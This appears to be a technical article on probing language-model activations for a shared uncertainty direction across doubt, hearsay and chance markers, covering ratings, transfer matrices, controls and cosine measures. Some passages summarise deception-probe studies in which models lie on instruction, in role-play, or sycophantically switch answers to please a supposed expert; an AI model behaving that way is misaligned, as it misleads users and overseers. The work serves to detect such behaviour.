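$$d_{\text{doubt}} = r + \sqrt2\,v_{\text{doubt}}, \qquad d_{\text{hearsay}} = r + \sqrt2\,v_{\text{hearsay}}, \qquad d_{\text{chance}} = r + \sqrt2\,v_{\text{chance}}$$

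One third of each contrast's squared length now lies along a common direction, so the case where the three kinds of uncertainty have separate directions looks like a mixture of shared and separate directions. The common direction is real, but it represents the claim being less likely rather than unsettled.

The two meanings come apart at the low end of the scale. A 5% chance makes the closure less likely than a 50% chance does, but also leaves less doubt about the outcome. Entropy is a standard measure of how open an outcome is:

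$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes/no outcome is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.29 bits at both 5% and 95%. A "less likely" direction would order the sentences 95%, 50%, 5%, while an "unsettled" direction would put the 50% sentences at one end and the 5% and 95% sentences together at the other. The item includes strong, middling and weak versions to distinguish these two directions. Weak hearsay is the hardest to write, since even an anonymous post may make a claim more believable than it would be with no information. "A source that is almost always wrong says that" may come closer to conveying a low probability.

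People should rate how strong these phrases are, because intuition is not a reliable guide. A simple procedure is to show each participant only one version of each item, so that they can't adjust their answer to fit the others, and ask how likely the closure is, from 0 to 100. The plain assertion needs ratings too, because readers may not take it as certain. An automatic score could help shortlist markers before the ratings. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, scored the certainty of explanations with a model developed for scientific writing. But such a score puts all hedging on a single scale, so it cannot establish that a hearsay marker and a chance marker are equally strong.

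The researcher can use the ratings to match versions across categories, for instance by comparing only doubt, hearsay and chance sentences with an average rating near 70. A strong version rated the same as the plain assertion is particularly useful, because if "A reliable source says that" and "There is a 90% chance that" both leave the rating unchanged but still move the activation in the same direction, a difference in rated likelihood cannot explain the movement.

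The other option is regression, which uses all the sentences:

$$h_i = \alpha_{\text{claim}(i)} + \beta\,p_i + \gamma_{c(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

$h_i$ is the activation for sentence $i$ and $p_i$ is its average rating. The vector $\alpha$ is the effect of the claim, $\beta$ is the change in the activation for each point of implied probability, $\gamma_c$ is the effect of category $c$ (zero for plain assertions), and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The vectors $\gamma_c$ replace the contrasts $d_c$. In the example above, $\beta = -r/20$ and $\gamma_c = \sqrt2\,v_c$, so the false overlap disappears.

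This works only if the ratings vary within categories. If every marked sentence had a rating of 70 and every plain assertion 90, no calculation could separate $\beta$ from $\gamma_c$. Noisy ratings also make the estimate of $\beta$ too small, which leaves part of the "less likely" direction in the category vectors. Adding $H(p_i)$ to the regression would remove the "unsettled" signal, so the regression would then test whether the categories share anything beyond the likelihood and openness of the claim.

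*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) offers some precedent for separating an event's category from its probability. Participants reliably distinguished impossible events, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, from inconceivable ones, such as baking a cake inside a sigh, but gave both kinds likelihood ratings near zero, with no statistical difference between them. Language models also assigned different probabilities to the two kinds of phrase. The precedent is imperfect because ratings near zero have little room to differ. Matching doubt, hearsay and chance near the middle of the likelihood scale would be a fairer test.

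Human ratings may not reflect how a particular model processes the sentences. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a statement was before and after they received further information, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". With the first wording, the answers moved an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points in the expected direction. "Someone said that" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and settings, and had no reliable effect in the other two. In several models it also made answers move in the wrong direction more often, so hearsay does not simply scale down the effect of the information.

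It therefore makes sense to collect ratings from the tested model too, although models tend to give extreme values. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single number, the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95% fell in all 15 configurations. In one configuration, however, the answers also moved 13.7 points less in response to new information.

A model's stated ratings can also fail to reflect differences in its activations. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, models asked directly for the grade of evidence had a median accuracy of 22.2%, slightly worse than guessing, but a linear estimator recovered much more from their activations. So sentences that a model rates equally may still differ along a "less likely" direction.

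### Which token to read

The researcher also has to decide at which token to read the activation. There are three obvious places.

The last word of the marker, such as "think" or "chance", is the word most closely tied to the kind of uncertainty, but it differs between categories, so any difference in activation may only reflect the different words. The plain assertion has no marker, so it has no marker activation to subtract.

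The last word of the claim, "Friday" in the example, is the same in every version and comes after the marker, so it is a good place to test whether the marker has changed how the model represents the claim. But its activation also contains a lot of information about the word itself, and a marker at the end of the sentence could not affect it.

The final full stop is also the same in every version and follows every marker, so activations can be read there wherever the marker appears. They may also carry information about the whole sentence, such as its length, topic and style, so the padded assertion is especially important at this position.

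The best choice is to record activations at both the last word of the claim and the full stop. A shared direction that appears at both positions is more likely to concern the claim than one that appears only at the full stop, which could be a summary of the sentence's style.

For *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) built 3,114 pairs of prompts. Each prompt contains a sentence with a gap and two options for filling it, such as "A) must" and "B) might". The prompts in a pair are identical except that one ends with "A" and the other with "B". The researchers read the activation at that last token, so the difference they measured includes the difference between the two letters as well as any difference in certainty. In all the examples they print, "A" is the certain option.

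Their measure, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is the average distance between the two activations in each pair at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{MSU}^{(\ell)} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert h_i^{(\ell,\text{certain})} - h_i^{(\ell,\text{uncertain})}\right\rVert$$

The category contrast averages the differences before measuring length, so differences in random directions cancel out, whereas in MSU they add up. In the worked model, two sets of plain assertions have a contrast of zero but an MSU of about 1.33, purely from noise. Adding a marker raises the MSU only to about 1.91.

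MSU rose from 2.67 in the first layer of a small Llama model to 31.96 in the last. Sridhar and colleagues take such increases as a sign that later layers encode uncertainty more strongly. But activations generally grow longer as layers add their updates, so the distance between the activations for almost any two prompts would tend to increase. Dividing by the typical activation length at each layer would help, as would comparing the results with pairs that end in "A" and "B" but offer two equally certain options.

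### Existing sentence sets

Several published sets could provide markers or test sentences, but each mixes the categories or leaves one out.

The prompts used by Sridhar and colleagues don't include hearsay or chance. Their sentences come from a collection of persuasive claims about policy, such as "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy and security." "Must" expresses an obligation here, so replacing it with "might" changes a demand into a possibility. The experiments covered three models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer.

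The oldest of these sets is from a 2010 competition in detecting uncertain language. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes 19,544 sentences from biology papers and 20,745 from Wikipedia, and 4,718 of the Wikipedia sentences are labelled "uncertain". The guidelines treat "probable", "allegedly" and "Rumour has it that" as cues for the same label, along with vague quantities such as "many". A probe trained on this label would be trained on doubt and hearsay together, so it could not show whether a probe for one transfers to the other. The sentences are also about different things, so they cannot be used to compare versions of one claim. If someone relabelled the cues by category, though, the sentences would be a useful test on natural text.

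Zhou and colleagues come closest to covering all three categories. They attached 50 expressions to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's". They classify 31 of these as "weakeners", including both "I think it's" and "I was told it's", and 17 of the 31 as referring to some source or basis for the information. A smaller set of expressions with numbers includes both "I'm 90% certain" and "70% chance it's". The list is a good source of markers once sorted into doubt, hearsay and chance, but models may know the answers to the questions.

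The largest set is EoBench, from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026), which expresses each of 3,462 claims in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 sentences. Unlike most sets, it separates hearsay ("I've heard that"), weak commitment ("might"), appeals to authority and reports of other people's beliefs, but it has no sentences about chance. Every claim contradicts a known fact, because the researchers wanted to test which wordings lead a model to accept the claim over the fact. Across 16 models, weak commitment and belief reports were less persuasive than average and appeals to authority were more persuasive, while hearsay did not differ significantly from the average. Using these sentences unchanged would therefore confound the kind of uncertainty with how persuasive the wording is. The templates are easy to reuse with invented claims, and adding templates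 for chance would supply the missing category.

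## Training a probe on one category and testing it on another

With matched sentences for all three categories, the most direct test of a common direction is transfer. We train a probe to separate doubt sentences from plain assertions, then apply it unchanged to hearsay sentences and plain assertions. If it ranks the hearsay sentences higher than the plain assertions, something it learned from doubt also applies to hearsay.

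### Filling the transfer matrix

At each layer, the researcher trains one probe per category and tests each probe on all three. The nine AUROCs form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training category and a column for each test category. The diagonal cells measure how well each probe detects its own category, and the other six measure transfer. The diagonal tests must also use held-out claims and markers, because markers seen in training would raise the diagonal scores and make transfer look worse by comparison.

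Two kinds of probe are worth training. A difference-of-means probe uses the category contrast as its weights. A logistic probe fits its weights to the labels, which puts less weight on directions along which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The two probes are the same in the worked model, where the noise is equal in every dimension, but they can disagree in a real language model.

In the mixed case, for example, raising the standard deviation of the noise along $u$ from 0.5 to 2 makes the logistic probe for doubt rely almost entirely on $v_{\text{doubt}}$, given plenty of training data. Its AUROC is 0.928 on doubt but only 0.534 on hearsay. The difference-of-means probe scores 0.754 on doubt and 0.634 on hearsay. A researcher who kept only the logistic probe because it detects doubt better would see little sign of the shared part, which makes up half of each contrast's squared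 length.

The scores also need confidence intervals, which a bootstrap can provide by drawing new samples from the data with replacement and recomputing the scores each time. It should resample both claims and markers, and keep all copies of a claim or marker on the same side of the split between training and test. There are fewer markers than claims, so one odd marker could change a cell considerably. There are only 15 ways to hold out two of a category's six markers, so the researcher can try them all and average the results. The best way to compare two cells is to compute their difference within each resample, because an unusual claim tends to affect both.

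### Transfer in the worked model

Let $w$ be the unit vector of a probe trained on category $A$. Marked sentences of category $B$ score $w \cdot d_B$ higher than plain assertions on average, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d_B}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert d_B \rVert \cos\theta_{AB}}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two contrasts. In the mixed case, the doubt probe points along $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$ and the hearsay contrast is $(1,0,1,0)$. The gap is $1/\sqrt2$, half of what the same probe achieves on doubt, and the AUROC is $\Phi(1) \approx 0.841$. In the shared case transfer costs nothing and the AUROC stays at 0.977. In the separate case the gap is zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

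A transfer score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of a probe trained on the tested category. An AUROC of 0.80 on hearsay would be poor if a hearsay probe reached 0.99, but excellent if that probe reached 0.82. In the worked model, we can make the comparison exact by applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both scores. The mixed case gives $\Phi^{-1}(0.841) = 1$ for transfer and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977) = 2$ within the category, and their ratio, 0.5, is the cosine of the angle between the contrasts. Real noise is uneven, but Ying and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis cosine, which adjusts for this, predicted transfer between truth probes almost perfectly.

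### Asymmetric, inverted and shifted scores

Transfer often works better in one direction than in the other. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of lie told by Google's Gemma 3 models. These were false answers given on instruction, lies told in a role-play, and statements that contradicted the model's own estimated belief. The AUROCs for the model with 4 billion parameters were:

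| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play lies | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| Role-play lies | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |

The role-play probe works on instructed lies, but the instructed-lie probe is useless on role-play. This asymmetry may not mean that role-play lies include the other kinds. In the formula above, the score depends on the length of the tested contrast and not on the length of the training contrast, so swapping the two categories can change the score even though the angle stays the same. If the hearsay contrast in the mixed case were half as long, $(0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)$, transfer from hearsay to doubt would still give 0.841, but transfer from doubt to hearsay would give 0.691. Contrast length alone could not produce the asymmetry in Kumar's table,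 where swapping the categories moves some scores to the other side of 0.5, but uneven noise can.

An AUROC below 0.5, such as 0.215, means that the probe usually ranks the two groups the wrong way round, and reversing its sign would give 0.785. The groups therefore differ along the probe's direction in both datasets, but with opposite signs. In the worked model, a hearsay contrast of $(-1, 0, 1, 0)$ would give the doubt probe an AUROC of 0.159. This could easily happen with uncertain language. If the doubt markers make a claim sound less likely and the hearsay markers make it sound more likely, as "The official notice confirms that" probably does, a probe that relies on likelihood will rank hearsay sentences below plain assertions. Such a result is not evidence for separate directions, and averaging it with a score of 0.785 would give 0.5 and hide two strong relationships.

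AUROC also does not depend on the threshold the probe uses to separate positive from negative. In the mixed case, the natural threshold for the doubt probe is halfway between the average plain score of 0 and the average doubt score of $\sqrt2$. This threshold flags 92% of doubt sentences and 8% of plain assertions, but only 50% of hearsay sentences. If a different prompt adds 1.5 to every score in the hearsay test, the ranking does not change and the AUROC is still 0.841, but the old threshold now flags 94% of the plain assertions. AUROC is the right measure for testing whether two categories share a direction. Anyone using the probe as a detector should also report how many sentences it flags at the threshold set in training.

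### Training on several categories at once

If transfer between pairs is poor, a natural next step is to train one probe on all three categories together. A joint difference-of-means probe points along the sum of the three contrasts. In the mixed case that sum is $(3,1,1,1)$, which has length $\sqrt{12}$. Its dot product with the doubt contrast is 4, so the gap is $4/\sqrt{12} \approx 1.155$ and the AUROC is 0.949.

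The joint probe still succeeds in the separate case. The sum is $(0,\sqrt2,\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, which has a positive dot product with every contrast, and the AUROC is 0.876 for each category. The contrasts share no component, but the probe detects all three because it adds their separate directions. For any set of contrasts, at least one direction has a positive dot product with them all unless some positively weighted sum of them is zero.

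A better test is to train the probe on two categories and test it on the third, so that it can't learn anything specific to the third. In the mixed case, a probe trained on doubt and hearsay points along $(2,1,1,0)$ and scores 0.876 on objective chance. In the separate case, a probe trained on the same two categories scores 0.5.

| Test | Shared | Mixed | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own category | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
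| One other category | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| Joint probe, all three categories | 0.977 | 0.949 | 0.876 |
| Left-out category | 0.977 | 0.876 | 0.5 |

A joint probe scores 0.876 on categories with nothing in common, and a probe tested on a left-out category that shares half of its contrast with the training categories gets the same score. Reporting only that "a general uncertainty probe reaches 0.88" would therefore not show whether doubt, hearsay and chance share one direction.

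Leaving out each category in turn can also show that two categories share a direction that the third does not. Suppose doubt and chance have their mixed contrasts and hearsay has its separate one. The probes trained without doubt and without chance each score 0.760 on the category left out, and the probe trained without hearsay scores 0.5 on hearsay.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

The most thorough published transfer study concerns truth. Ying and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for their main experiments and repeated key results on smaller Llama and Qwen models. They assembled true and false statements of five types:

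- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, based on whether people would generally judge an action to be right

There were about 1,200 statements of each type except the ethical one, which had 4,000.

The researchers added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, the model first answered multiple-choice science questions, then saw the same questions again after a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then broke the user's expectation, so they labelled true statements as lies.

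Logistic probes scored above 0.95 within every domain, and probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four. A probe trained on definitional truth, for instance, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. However, the truth probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types, perhaps because its labels were reversed. The researchers chose the layer and probe design by average transfer score across the five truth types, which favours high transfer among those types.

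A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that general truth directions exist, which is correct under their definition because it requires only that a direction encode truth in every domain. The joint probe in the worked model's separate case also meets that definition, even though it is only a sum of unrelated directions.

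Their high scores make the two possibilities especially hard to tell apart. Suppose the five truth types shared one direction, and each kind of lying had its own direction at right angles to it. If each of these three directions had an AUROC of 0.999 on its own data, a joint probe that weighted them equally would score 0.963 on each dataset. We would therefore expect strong joint performance with or without a common component. To explain why their general direction failed to improve the model's answers in a steering experiment, Ying and colleagues suggest that such directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones.

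In another of their experiments, which is closer to leaving a category out, they trained probes on four truth types together, without the ethical one, and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B chat model and 0.59 for an 8B one. It was 0.74 for the base versions of both, which had not been trained further to become chat assistants. This is better evidence than the joint probe that factual truth and sycophantic lying share something, and it suggests that the shared part is small, at least in chat models. For doubt, hearsay and chance, it would be worth testing both a base model and its chat version, since chat training may change how a model treats hedged language.

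### Why one layer or one prompt is not enough

Poulis and colleagues found that transfer can depend on the layer. They trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

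A probe that registered only whether the city and the country belong together would behave exactly like the early-layer probes. "Paris" and "France" match, which makes the affirmative sentence true and the negated one false. Poulis and colleagues measured the change across layers by splitting truth-related variation into a direction that reverses under negation and a general one that does not. At layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the variance and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more. An earlier study had examined only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that layer 12 is partway through the transition from one direction to the other.

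They also compared bare statements with the same statements after "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the probe directions from the two prompts were almost orthogonal in many layers, and probes trained on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when tested with the question. With bare statements, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to simple facts at layer 25, but with an instruction to judge correctness, their average AUROC was 0.96. The two prompts end in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, but a control version that ended in a full stop gave consistent results.

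The transfer matrix for doubt, hearsay and chance should cover every layer and at least two prompts, such as the sentence alone and the sentence followed by "How certain is this?". A researcher who wants to report one layer as the main result should choose it using validation data, not the transfer scores from the final test.

Testing a probe at a layer where the other category is hard to detect could also make transfer look worse than it is. Kumar checked for this in the two largest Gemma models by retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the tested kind of lie. Average transfer fell by 0.048 in the 12B model and 0.028 in the 27B model, so mismatched layers do not explain the failures.

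Kumar's other argument against a single direction is weaker. It relies on a probe restricted to the largest principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, which scored only 0.61 to 0.80 on instructed lies. That direction need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. Kumar's ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

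### Transfer between kinds of implausibility

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the topic of objective chance, though it is about how plausible events are. It compared sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable.

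Modal difference vectors were built in the same way as category contrasts, from activations at the final full stop of sentences that differed only in plausibility. The four categories give six vectors, one for each pair of categories. A new pair of sentences was classified by which sentence had the higher dot product with the vector.

Ordering matched pairs is an easier test than AUROC, because both sentences in a pair describe nearly the same event and most differences between topics cancel. If topics added variation along $u$ with a standard deviation of 1 in the worked model's shared case, a probe would still order 97.7% of matched pairs correctly, but its AUROC across all sentences would fall to 0.814. The accuracies that studies report on matched pairs are therefore not directly comparable with the transfer matrix.

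Lepori and colleagues built the vectors from one dataset and tested them on three others with different reasons for implausibility. The impossible events in the first dataset broke physical laws, while one test set included biological impossibilities. Its inconceivable events misused abstract nouns, while other test sets had objects acting like people, as in "The laptop bought the teacher." In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors classified pairs at least as well as the model's sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. They even worked on pairs with the same words in a different order. The six smaller models gave mixed results.

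The vectors also reflected human judgements. The researchers used positions along three of them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. In examples they selected from Google's Gemma-2-9B, the predicted shares for staying awake for five hours, five days and five years were 0.94, 0.67 and 0.25, while the actual shares among participants were 1.0, 0.53 and 0.05. Predictions based on sentence probability were around 0.6 for all three.

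These results show that a contrast built from one set of sentences can transfer to a different kind of example, but not that it would transfer to "There is a 5% chance that the bridge will be closed." Lepori and colleagues' sentences state every event as fact, so the model has to use information about the world that isn't in the text to identify cleaning a cloud as something nobody does. In the bridge sentence, the text gives the probability and the event is ordinary. The stated probability can also conflict with the event's plausibility, as in "There is a 95% chance that someone will clean a cloud."

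Plausibility may not be a single scale either. Positions along the probable–improbable vector correlated with people's ratings of how likely an event was, but positions along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence was to imagine.

The probable–improbable vector would still be useful as a fourth row in the transfer matrix. If doubt, hearsay and chance sentences all scored as less plausible than plain assertions on this vector, that would suggest the three categories share a drop in implied probability. If the vector did not separate any of them from plain assertions, but the doubt probe worked on hearsay and chance, lower plausibility would be a poor explanation for the transfer.

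### Checking that a probe detects more than markers

Because the marker words reveal the category, a high AUROC within a category is weak evidence that the probe detects meaning. One check is to train and test a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is the number of times each word appears in a sentence, on the same splits as the probe. This produces a second transfer matrix based on wording alone.

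Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well wording alone predicts the labels in several well-known probing studies, using counts of short runs of words and letters. Some of the published scores could be matched without a language model. For statements that one number is larger than another, wording predicted truth with 99% accuracy. In a study of whether a chatbot represents its user's age, gender, education and social status, wording predicted these attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, about as well as the probes did.

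Transfer results held up better. A wording classifier trained on number comparisons was at chance (49%) on translations from Spanish to English, whereas the published truth probes reached 97%. Garg expresses the difference as a share of the available room for improvement:

$$\frac{\text{probe score} - \text{wording score}}{1 - \text{wording score}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

If a doubt probe scored 0.70 on hearsay and the wording classifier scored 0.65, perhaps because the two categories share words such as "I", the same calculation would give only 0.14.

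Wording can also push transfer accuracy below chance. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements was wrong about every "smaller than" statement, and the published probe for one Llama-2 model was right only 7% of the time. The wording classifier was 35% accurate when trained on affirmative statements about cities and tested on negated ones, because the negated set repeats the same city-country pairs with the labels reversed. Memorised pairs may therefore have contributed to the inversion that Poulis and colleagues saw in early layers. However, 35% accuracy is much less extreme than an AUROC near 0, and memorised pairs would not explain why the probes recover in later layers.

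Another check is to train the probe on shuffled labels. An activation in an 8B Llama model has 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can perfectly fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training sentences. The researcher shuffles the "marked" and "plain" labels within each claim, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times. The test scores from these runs should centre on 0.5, and the score from the true labels should be higher than nearly all of them.

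A stricter version assigns arbitrary labels to the markers. Sentences with "I think that" and "Perhaps" could be labelled positive, and those with "I suspect that" and "My guess is that" negative. A probe may apply these labels correctly to new claims just by recognising the words. If it does this as accurately as a probe trained to separate doubt from plain assertions, a high score on familiar markers is little evidence that the second probe detects doubt, and only scores on unseen markers count as evidence.

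None of these checks will catch a confound in the prompt. In Kumar's data, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model had not lied when told to. The 4B model's probe scored 0.999 on those answers and 0.998 on the real lies, so it may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself. Nyoma (2026) reports in *Rift* that a deception probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but cautions that every lie came from the same role-play template. A doubt probe could likewise transfer perfectly to hearsay by detecting an introduction that all the marked sentences shared and the plain assertions lacked.

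## Measuring the angles between directions and subspaces

In the worked model, the angle between two contrasts determines how well a probe transfers from one category to the other. Researchers can also measure this angle directly from the mean activations, without training a probe. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta_{AB} = \frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{\lVert d_A\rVert\,\lVert d_B\rVert}$$

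The cosine is 1 for contrasts that point the same way, 0 for contrasts at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Because the formula divides by the lengths, two categories can have a cosine of 1 even if one category's markers shift the activation much more than the other's.

In the shared case, the cosine between doubt and hearsay is 1. In the mixed case, the contrasts are $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1,0)$. Their dot product is 1 and each has length $\sqrt2$, so the cosine is 0.5 and the angle is 60°. In the separate case, the cosine is 0.

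### Why beating chance shows little

Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. For $d = 4096$ that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 between the doubt and hearsay directions would be more than six standard deviations above zero.

This baseline is very easy to beat because it assumes that a contrast could point anywhere in the space, whereas real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimensionality of their truth data below 100, in an 8,192-dimensional space. Cosines between random directions in 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cosine of 0.1 could easily arise by chance.

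A researcher can estimate the chance level for the actual data by randomly flipping the sign of each claim's marked-minus-plain difference, recomputing the contrasts, and repeating this many times. The random flips remove any consistent effect of the markers but preserve the directions along which the activations vary.

Even a cosine well above that level may come only from the extra length of marked sentences. To check, a researcher can also compute a contrast for the padded plain assertions. If doubt and hearsay have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and each has a cosine of 0.45 with the padding contrast, most of their similarity probably comes from the extra words.

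### Noise shrinks the cosine

A contrast estimated from a limited number of sentences includes some noise, and in thousands of dimensions the noise adds up. Suppose the worked model had 4,096 dimensions with the same noise in each, and that each contrast came from 320 marked sentences and 320 plain assertions. The expected squared length of the noise would be

$$4096 \times 0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{320} + \tfrac{1}{320}\right) = 6.4$$

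The squared length of the true contrast is only 2, so two independent estimates of it would have a cosine of about $2/(2+6.4) \approx 0.24$. A researcher could measure an angle of 76° between doubt and hearsay even if the two shared exactly the same direction.

Split-half reliability offers a correction. The researcher estimates the doubt contrast twice, from two separate halves of the data, and takes the cosine between the two estimates as its reliability $r_{\text{doubt}}$. After doing the same for hearsay, we can estimate the true cosine:

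$$\cos\theta_{\text{true}} \approx \frac{\cos\theta_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{doubt}}\; r_{\text{hearsay}}}}$$

With an observed cosine of 0.45 and reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.75, the corrected cosine is $0.45/\sqrt{0.45} \approx 0.67$, which reduces the angle from 63° to 48°. The reliabilities and the observed cosine need to come from samples of the same size. The correction is risky when reliability is low. If both reliabilities were 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the observed cosine would become 0.2 in the corrected cosine.

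The researcher can split the data by claim to check how precisely the contrast has been measured for one set of markers. Splitting by marker, with "I think that" and "Perhaps" in one half and "I suspect that" and "My guess is that" in the other, shows how similar doubt markers are to each other. If the directions from these two halves have a cosine of only 0.5, a cosine of 0.5 between doubt and hearsay is as high as we could reasonably expect.

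### A common baseline inflates it

The other distortion has the opposite effect. If a researcher subtracts the average for the same plain assertions from the doubt, hearsay and chance averages, any noise in the plain average enters all three contrasts. In the example above, the plain average contributes a squared length of 3.2, half of the noise, and this part is identical in every contrast.

| Case | True cosine | Separate plain assertions | Same plain assertions |
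|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Separate | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |

With the same plain assertions, the separate case has a cosine of 0.38, which looks like good evidence of a common direction. The mixed case gives the right result only because the two distortions happen to cancel. The problem gets worse with fewer plain assertions, and it can easily arise in a set with four marked sentences for every plain one.

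The solution is to divide the claims in half. The researcher estimates the doubt contrast from one half and the hearsay contrast from the other, using the plain assertions from the same half for each, then swaps the halves and averages the two cosines. The researcher also estimates the reliabilities from halves, because the correction requires matching sample sizes.

Separate halves remove only the shared noise. They do not remove the effect of sentence length, which still requires the padded assertions.

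### Mahalanobis cosine

Ordinary cosine treats all dimensions alike, including those in which activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead compared the weight vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$ of two probes with a Mahalanobis cosine:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary in each dimension and which dimensions vary together.

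Suppose two probes both have a weight of 1 on a direction with a variance of 1. Each probe also has random weights, with a total squared length of 9, spread over thousands of other directions, each with a variance of 0.001. The probes' ordinary cosine is about $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, but their Mahalanobis cosine is $1/(1+0.009) \approx 0.99$. The random weights greatly lower the ordinary cosine but have almost no effect on the probes' scores.

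This is close to what happened with truth. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truth, even though transfer between those two was almost perfect. Across all pairs, the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit explains. In simulations with five kinds of data distribution, $R^2$ ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for the ordinary one.

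The prediction is probably so good because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test sentences. The numerator of the formula is the covariance between the scores, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A good hearsay probe's scores on hearsay sentences closely follow the labels, so a doubt probe whose scores correlate strongly with the hearsay probe's must also rank those sentences well.

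Probe transfer and a high Mahalanobis cosine should count as one piece of evidence for a shared direction, because they are not independent. The Mahalanobis cosine still helps explain why the ordinary cosine between two probes can be misleading.

The ordinary cosine between category contrasts can differ from the cosine between the probes' weight vectors. In the mixed case with the standard deviation of the noise along $u$ raised to 2, where the logistic probe for doubt transferred poorly to hearsay, the contrasts still have a cosine of 0.5. The logistic probes' weight vectors have an ordinary cosine of 0.004 and, on hearsay data, a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.08. If a report gives only "the cosine between doubt and hearsay", readers can't tell which of these three quantities it is.

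The angle between two probes also depends on how the researcher fits the probes. In three Llama models, Ying and colleagues found that the probe for sycophantic lying was closer in direction to the other truth probes in the base version than in the chat version. In two Qwen models, the same difference appeared only with stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps the probe's weights small.

### Comparing subspaces

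A single contrast may not fully describe a category. "I think that", "Perhaps" and "I suspect that" could each shift the activation differently, so doubt might occupy a subspace with several dimensions. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on.

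To compute them, we describe each subspace by a matrix, $B_A$ or $B_B$, whose $k$ columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. A singular value decomposition breaks the matrix $B_A^\top B_B$ into two rotations and a set of stretching factors, called singular values. These are the cosines of the principal angles:

$$B_A^\top B_B = P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1, \ldots, \cos\theta_k)\,Q^\top, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

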